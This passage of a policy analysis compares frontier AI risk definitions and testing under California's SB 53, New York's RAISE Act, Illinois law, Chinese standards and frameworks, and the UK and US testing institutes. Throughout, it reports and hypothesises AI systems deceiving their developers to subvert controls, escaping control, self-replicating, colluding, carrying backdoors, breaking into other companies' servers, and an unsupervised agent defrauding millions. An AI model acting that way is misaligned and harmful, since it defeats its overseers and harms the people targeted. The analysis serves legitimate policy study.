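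The act excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military operation. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

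### The duties attached to it

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a safety framework. It describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its own models internally.

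A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. They must confidentially send summaries of any risk assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

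All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or bodily injury;
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
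- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these, a model deceiving its developer, can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

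None of these duties prescribes a test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies publish. Companies need only say whether and how they address catastrophic risks. A company would struggle to defend a framework that never mentioned radiological weapons, because it must describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk and the definition names such weapons. But it could cover them in a paragraph and run a short benchmark.

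The act has more force once a company has made a promise. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. A company that has promised an uplift study on biological weapons therefore risks a penalty if it skips the study, although it may change the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Each penalty is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with these duties. The threat of a penalty also gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

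The definition also affects which employee reports the law protects. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That provision would not protect an employee who reported that a model was good at manipulating voters, unless the company had also violated the act.

### A pathogen, an election and two million frauds

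Suppose first that a model guides someone with basic laboratory training through making a contagious virus for an attack, and troubleshoots each failed step. This counts as a catastrophic risk under the clause on expert-level assistance with weapons. The clause applies even though a person directs the work, because it has no condition about human oversight.

The developer's best defence would be the exclusion for public information. That exclusion would cover a model that only repeated a published protocol, but it should not cover advice fitted to one person's failed experiment, which is not available in a similar form elsewhere. The committee's analysis makes the same distinction between a search engine that points to information about deadly pathogens and a model that synthesises it into guidance. Because the clause refers to a "weapon", it might not apply if a careless student made the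 virus out of curiosity and it escaped, whereas the Code's CBRN entry expressly includes accidents.

Suppose a political group has a model hold private conversations with millions of voters, and the false stories it tells them change the result of an election. This does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Persuasion is not among the listed kinds of conduct, but even if it were, the case would fail the harm threshold, because a stolen election is neither an injury nor a loss of property. A model that escaped its developer and ran the same campaign on its own would be engaging in listed conduct, but it would fall outside the definition for the same reason. It would be covered only if the campaign could foreseeably lead to something like deadly riots.

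The third case is harder to decide. A user tells an AI agent to raise money and stops paying attention. Over eight months the agent phones two million people, poses as a relative in trouble and takes $600 from each, $1.2 billion in all. Theft by false pretense is on the list, nobody supervised the agent, and the total is above the threshold. Whether the case meets the definition depends on whether all these thefts count as a "single incident".

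The developer would argue that these were two million incidents of $600 each. The attorney general could answer that one agent carried out one plan from one instruction, and cite the act's statement that courts should construe it liberally. The developer probably has the better reading, since people don't usually call eight months of separate phone calls a single incident. If the agent had emptied the same accounts in one night through a flaw in a payment system, the attorney general would probably win. If a criminal gang had directed the calls throughout, the scheme would also not meet the condition on human oversight.

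### Two broader predecessors

In August 2024, California's legislature had passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Both bills used the term "critical harm". The table uses the enrolled text of SB 1047, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the first version of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

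| | SB 1047 (August 2024) | RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) and RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Financial threshold | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single-incident condition | No | No | Yes |
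| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime without meaningful human intervention | Any kind, without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, without meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
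| Evasion of control | No separate entry | No separate entry | Separate entry |
| Catch-all | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | None | None |
| Ban on release | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |

All these texts name CBRN weapons, so they all cover the pathogen. The older texts would have been much more likely to cover the frauds, because a prosecutor could add up the losses. Neither the first RAISE Act nor the current laws would cover the stolen election. A prosecutor could have invoked SB 1047's catch-all, but it covered only harms "to public safety and security", and a court might have thought a stolen election too different from mass death.

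Some changes broadened the definition. The amended RAISE Act halved the casualty threshold in the first act and listed evasion of control separately. Unlike California's definition, the first act also set three conditions for harm that another person inflicted with a model. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

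Newsom's veto message does not explain why the list of harms shrank. As quoted by the committee, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test, so its main duties apply to even fewer companies.

Industry opposition better explains much of the change. The committee states that legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", added the exclusions for public information and federal activity, dropped audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law.

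The most important loss for testing was a set of requirements outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The first RAISE Act required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail. The procedure had to examine whether a model could evade control, and whether it could increase the risk of critical harm if someone misused it, modified it, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model. Developers also had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. SB 1047 had a similar requirement for a testing procedure. Under the current laws, a developer can publish its thresholds and a summary of results without giving anyone the means to check them.

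### How the definition spread

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders then strengthened.

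Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier text and adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the exclusions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, wrongly states that New York requires 100 casualties, which was the threshold in the earlier text.

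New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle the subjects their frameworks cover. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules for it. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protections.

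Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The American Enterprise Institute's October report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), lists the same three states. The act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and its penalties match New York's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Its duty to publish a framework does not start until 2028.

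Illinois also restored the yearly independent third-party audit that California had dropped, likewise starting in 2028. Auditors will see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, so an audit could reveal that a company skipped biological tests it had promised in its framework. Because the act doesn't cover election manipulation, an audit could not make a company test for it.

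A developer can now write one framework for all three states without reconciling different lists of risks. According to Capitol News Illinois, lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, enough to make their rules a de facto national standard. That standard covers what companies disclose, and none of the three laws bans releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

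### Proposals that could change it

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced two bills in May 2026 that would strengthen New York's duties. One, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law*, would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The other, also titled *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), concerns third-party verification of compliance. Minimum standards would matter more for testing because they could stop a company from relying on one weak benchmark to test for a listed danger.

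LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Governor Newsom, facing alarm over rogue AI incidents, had ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed SB 1047. The order cannot change SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because only legislation can amend a statute.

Federal legislation could affect all three states. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that members of Congress were already introducing frontier-model bills when California acted. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White say New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state laws with comprehensive federal legislation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

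A federal bill's effect on the state definitions would depend on its preemption clause. If Congress barred states from regulating the safety of frontier models, the state definitions would lose their effect, and any list in the federal act would replace them. If Congress barred states only from imposing conflicting duties, they could keep their definitions and even extend them. A bill that set a national minimum would leave the state definitions unchanged.

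The states have also prepared for federal rules that do not override theirs. California and New York may let developers meet a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least as strict as their own. Illinois adds the condition that the federal rules require equivalent audits. The state definition would remain in force, although a developer might report incidents under a federal one.

### Is the definition too narrow?

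The committee defends a short list mainly by asking whether AI models create risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended this test, known as marginal risk. The committee thinks the listed conduct meets the test because it used to require expert knowledge, such as a biologist's training to design a new pathogen or a programmer's skill to carry out a large cyberattack.

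Legal certainty is another reason to define catastrophic risk by deaths and dollars. Companies face penalties for missing reports and misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so they need to know what the term covers. Officials can count deaths and dollars much more easily than they can measure damage to democracy. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reports that critics found the first RAISE Act's definitions too vague, even though the act had numerical thresholds. The “100 million people” it gives as the casualty threshold is incorrect.

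Marginal risk is a good argument for including weapons, but it hardly justifies leaving out persuasion. The committee's analysis cites research finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, particularly with access to personal information, and warns that manipulation at scale could undermine democratic institutions. A machine that can hold a tailored conversation with every voter adds far more risk than a search engine. The law doesn't cover that risk because its thresholds count only deaths, injuries and property damage.

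The committee also observes that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations have already had real effects, whereas loss of control is less established. The definition covers loss of control but omits the other three, at least in their usual forms. Its defenders can reply, as in the EU debate, that the less certain danger may be far worse and that other laws can deal with the rest. New York, for example, adopted separate rules on chatbots and synthetic media in 2025. Those rules may reduce the harms, but they do not add them to a developer's catastrophic risk assessments.

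The single-incident condition raises a different problem because it excludes harm that builds up over time. A companion chatbot could, for example, make vulnerable users more isolated and contribute to 60 deaths over two years. That would exceed the threshold of 50 people, but the deaths would not come from a single incident, and encouraging despair is not on the list of conduct.

A reasonable defence of this result is that a sudden catastrophe may leave no time to correct a mistake, so companies should look for one in advance, whereas regulators can notice a slow harm and respond while it is still growing. This defence is weaker for fraud by AI agents, which could take a billion dollars from millions of people before investigators connected the cases.

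Legislators could bring the $1.2 billion fraud within the definition by counting a series of related incidents together. SB 1047 did this for attacks on critical infrastructure by referring to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Legislators would have to say what makes incidents related, perhaps that the same agent acted on the same instruction. The election would remain outside the definition unless they also recognised a kind of harm other than death, injury or lost property.

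## Chinese risk lists, from content security to frontier risk

China's rules for public chatbots set the tests, the number of questions and the pass marks, whereas California, New York and Illinois let developers choose their own tests and pass marks. The Chinese tests cover politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. Biological weapons and loss of control appear mainly in documents with less legal force, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee publishes as guidance. Research bodies have done the most detailed work on frontier risks, including red lines and published test results, but they cannot require developers to follow it.

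### What a public chatbot has to pass

The binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published them, and they took effect in August 2023, according to Pinsent Masons' *China issues guidance for generative AI service providers*.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turned the Measures into a test in February 2024. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, companies should assess a service and submit the report when they file the service with the authorities. If a company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report.

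A national standard with nearly the same test, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it under the title *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. In practice a company has little reason to do so, because the standard exists to support filing and gives officials a reference for judging services. CSET, which published an English translation, considers the enforceability of the stricter measures unclear because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

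Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert the state or to separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
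| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, misuse of a person's likeness, breaches of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in fields such as medical information and critical infrastructure |

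Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so the list can cover new kinds of content without being amended.

Testing starts with the training data. The company samples each source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also compiles at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. The table gives the minimum figures in the 2025 standard.

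| What the company tests | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% free of the listed risks |
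| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company can't pass by adding a strict filter to a model that would otherwise fail.

The standard includes questions that the model should answer, because companies could otherwise avoid forbidden content by programming their chatbots to refuse anything sensitive. These questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health.

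The pass marks apply to average scores across all the risks, so a model can pass even if it does badly on one of them. Suppose a company uses the smallest permitted number of questions about separatism, which is 50 of the 2,000 content questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse. Random samples would include about 25 of the 50 and 12 of the 20. A model that failed only those questions would score 97.5% and 96% and pass both tests.

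TC260-003 put all the figures in its main text. GB/T 45654-2025 keeps the 90% requirement there but moves the question bank sizes and refusal rates to an appendix "for reference".

The main text of the 2025 standard also drops a sentence from TC260-003, a change that matters more for frontier risk. In that sentence, TC260 had told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no questions or pass marks to the sentence, and none of these dangers is among the 31 risks. One possible reason for dropping it is that an assessor could hardly have checked whether a company had been cautious.

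The standard would be of limited use for frontier risks even if the sentence had stayed, because it covers only services that generate content for the public. A model that a company is still developing or uses only internally falls outside it. The EU Code, by contrast, covers a model's development as well as its release.

### Severe risks in the Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers both ordinary and catastrophic dangers and pairs each kind of risk with countermeasures. TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0 divides nearly thirty risks into three types. Inherent risks, such as biased training data, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use, and derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment,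 such as lost jobs.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already included access to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons knowledge, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 mainly added detail and countermeasures, though some accounts make it sound like China's first official mention of severe risks. For example, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace count the misuse of CBRN weapons as part of a "significant evolution in risks covered" in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

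On weapons, version 2.0 describes how extremist groups could obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This may well help, but it does not prevent the retrieval that TC260 describes, because a model can look up documents it was not trained on. A developer would have to test the finished system to know how much it could still help an attacker.

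Version 2.0 also has a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first is to set up a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Sheehan and Singer note that this version was the first authoritative Chinese text to discuss the risks of models that anyone can download, including the risk that criminals could use them to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure is to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from such models, which does little to prevent criminal misuse.

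The English version of this text uses "loss of control" both for AI that escapes human authority and for weapons knowledge that spreads too widely. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. In general Chinese usage, it can mean that a thing no longer works according to rules or human wishes, or that people have lost the ability to manage it. An evaluator would need different tests for these meanings, because a study of how easily people obtain weapons knowledge would not show whether a model resists being shut down.

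Version 2.0's other main addition is a grading scheme. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious" risk. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, where people use it and on what scale. Regulators in each sector are meant to adapt these broad factors, and the scheme sets no test score at which a model moves up a level.

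None of this binds developers. Sheehan and Singer liken the Framework's status to that of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into standards and regulation much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks.

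TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance. The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this development will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. It also describes cyberattacks that AI makes more automated and larger in scale, and risks that spread from computer networks into the physical world.

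Version 3.0 includes a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and its governance principles include preventing loss of control. These changes make official guidance more relevant to incidents like those of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. But Version 3.0 is a technical committee's framework, and developers would have a duty to test for these risks only if a standard or regulation based on it required them to.

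### Red lines and yellow lines

Chinese researchers have gone further than officials in defining and testing frontier risks. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four risk domains and links each to a source of danger:

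- **Misuse** comes from outsiders who exploit a model to cause harm.
- **Loss of control** comes from a model's own tendency to undermine control.
- **Accidents** come from human error or a model's misjudgement in safety-critical infrastructure.
- **Systemic risks** come from a mismatch between widely used AI and existing institutions.

"Loss of control" and "systemic" have the Safety Report's meanings here, not the EU's. Accidents are a separate domain, whereas the EU Code treats major accidents only as a candidate risk.

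The framework sets red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the current version, 2.0, has specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These four closely match the Code's mandatory risks, except that the Code also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear harm.

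Evaluators apply the thresholds by considering a model's deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. A model that can diagnose a failed virology experiment poses less risk in a service for vetted hospital laboratories than in a free public app, because the app gives far more potential attackers access to that capability.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported the first results in July 2025. It covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but it was crossed by some reasoning models, which work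 through a problem step by step before answering.

The report found that no model had crossed the early-warning threshold for cyber offence, but those results are now old. About a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used more complex cyber scenarios. It also examined how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and it tested safeguards as well as dangers. But it covered only five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It measured how well models persuade other models, which is cheaper than recruiting volunteers but provides only indirect evidence about manipulating people, the harm the red line concerns.

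Other Chinese institutions have begun similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a frontier risk evaluation from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI adapted the Shanghai framework for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its use or recall it, and others can remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want more cautious thresholds for acting on test results than for a model that stays on a company's servers. They also add a fourth factor to the analysis, society's resilience to the harm.

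Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse. This is debatable for loss of control. They say themselves that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and that would make it much harder to respond if copies of the model began to act against their users' wishes. They say they will add the two domains if evidence emerges.

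Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), which both work on frontier risks, helped draft the content rules in TC260-003. A lack of contact with people who understand frontier risks therefore probably does not explain why the content test is narrow.

### Two answers from one chatbot

Suppose an employer asks a public chatbot whether to hire applicants from a certain province, and it answers that people from there are dishonest. This is discrimination by region, one of the 31 risks, so the answer fails the content test. One failure in a sample of 1,000 lowers the model's score by a tenth of a percentage point. The answer raises no frontier risk, since a much weaker model could have given the same answer.

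Another user pastes in notes from a failed attempt to grow a virus, without giving a reason. The chatbot finds the mistake and explains how to correct it. The answer is polite, accurate and free of politics, so keyword searches and software trained to spot forbidden content would probably pass it. Under the Shanghai framework it is a warning sign, because the biological evaluations include diagnosing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

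A strict assessor could try to fail the second answer under the entry on harm to health or under a catch-all entry. But the assessor would first have to recognise the danger, which takes training in virology. The question would also have to be in the question bank. The standard requires only 20 questions on harm to physical or mental health, and a company could write all of them about self-harm and fake medicines.

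The content standard may even encourage the dangerous answer. Under it, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. A request for help with a failed experiment fits neither category unless the user reveals a plan to hurt people.

### How far has China moved?

Experts close to the process see a large change. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called Framework 2.0 a "major leap" because its core aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology and one of the main drafters of TC260-003, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. These readings show how informed insiders want others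 to understand the text, but insiders also have a reason to present their work as important.

Geopolitechs is more sceptical. It argues that the CAC became cautious after issuing its rules on generative AI and has not rushed to make new binding law. In its view, the yearly frameworks let the regulator keep its influence without regulating. It also argues that much of the academic debate about AI risk has had little effect on policy.

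Sheehan and Singer fall between these views. They think the Framework is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and is more than diplomacy. One sign is that the CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. But they expect the main purpose of binding rules to remain controlling political content. They also think that China gives development more weight than risk, and that its system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the US system.

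The 2026 Framework supports part of this middle reading. TC260 gives more attention to self-improving AI and agents, but its principles still rank innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务).

Guidance can become an obligation quickly, as the labelling rules did, but labelling concerns content, which the CAC already regulated. TC260-003 had one sentence relevant to frontier risks, but the document no longer had it by the time it became a national standard. That standard dates from April 2025, before versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Framework, so it is weaker evidence of official priorities today.

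The planned standard on grading risks is more likely to bring change. If TC260 tied the highest risk levels to particular tests, and regulators made the grade part of filing, a company would have to submit evidence on weapons or cyberattacks along with the results of its 2,000 content questions. But if the grade depends only on broad descriptions of a system's intelligence, use and scale, a company could grade its system without testing for either danger.

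## Government testing institutes: mandates, budgets and test programmes

China's content standard leaves most testing to companies, but in Britain, the United States and the EU, public bodies also test advanced models themselves or pay specialists to do so. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, need developers' consent, so their mandates mainly determine how they spend their own time and money. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under the AI Act. Since 2023 the British and American governments have focused their institutes more tightly on national security, and in Britain also on crime. The EU has budgeted for tests of its four mandatory risks and of a fifth group that includes discrimination.

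### How a mandate becomes a test

The UK AI Safety Institute's work on chemistry and biology followed the usual steps. Its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed biological and chemical science among the areas in which evaluations would assess how much a model could help malicious actors. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the institute started with risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had its own experts or a partner with them. The need for expertise favours domains where the state already employs specialists. The institute could turn to the Ministry of Defence's laboratory for dangerous science, but a similar partner for emotional dependence on chatbots would be harder to find.

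In August 2024, nine months after the institute's founding document, DSIT advertised a 12-month contract worth £950,000 in *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024). The supplier would help calibrate automated graders, which means checking that software scores a model's answers as an expert would. It would also support uplift studies with human participants and "compliance evaluations", which presumably measure how often a model goes along with a dangerous request. Under a separate contract, DSIT paid about £64,000 for a review of the institute's risk assessment methods.

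The UK AI Safety Institute can't evaluate every release, so it picks the models it considers most likely to have harmful capabilities, and it needs their developers' agreement to test them. In a progress report in early 2024, it announced that it had begun testing models before deployment, with 23 technical researchers on staff. The institute does not declare models safe or decide whether a company may release them.

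### What the UK institute kept and dropped

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The table compares the institute's founding document with Kyle's announcement and with his letter explaining the change to a parliamentary committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025).

| Domain | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Priority | Priority |
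| Cyberattacks | Priority | Priority |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Priority, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Priority | Kept as a risk for the future |
| Safeguards against misuse | Priority | Not mentioned |
| Persuasion and effects on democracy | Priority | Not mentioned as a test area |
| Psychological and privacy harms | Priority | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Outside the institute's focus |
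| Freedom of speech | Not named | Outside the institute's focus |

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise in the same press release that its work "won't change". But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start, and its purchasing plans partly support this. A month before the institute was renamed, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) invited suppliers to discuss a planned £19.5 million of research over three years. The ministry was already looking for experts in criminal misuse and did not mention bias by name, though it did ask for work on persuasion and on "wider societal impacts", which could have included bias.

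The subjects Kyle did not mention have received more attention from the institute than bias, which he ruled out. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, covers chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, safeguards and loss of control, but also persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. This is a broader programme than the ministerial letter alone suggested. A short mandate gives staff considerable freedom to choose what to test, provided that the minister has not ruled a subject out.

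Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This could matter for Chinese open-weight models, which the institute can download and test without the developer's agreement.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in November 2023 that the new US institute and the British one would work together "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The US institute had much less money, with an initial budget of $10 million according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a partly machine-written wiki. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST said would support research "across a range of risk areas". The two institutes later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together.

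That range became more specific on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI a mandate to lead unclassified evaluations and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but the word "demonstrable" works much like the evidence rule in NIST's catalogue of generative AI risks, and it gives CAISI less reason to examine loss of control than hacking. The mandate does not mention loss of control, bias or manipulation by American models.

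Lutnick also gave CAISI the new task of assessing the AI systems of "adversaries" for hidden backdoors, other covert behaviour and malign foreign influence. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured the models' performance, their security flaws and how often they repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese government. The last of these is a test for one kind of political bias, and CAISI could run it because its mandate covers foreign influence as a security risk. The mandate includes no comparable instruction to check American models for slanted answers.

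Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie is largely right about weapons and hacking, which stayed on the list. Carvao's criticism applies better to other risks, since a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated is now harder to add to the programme.

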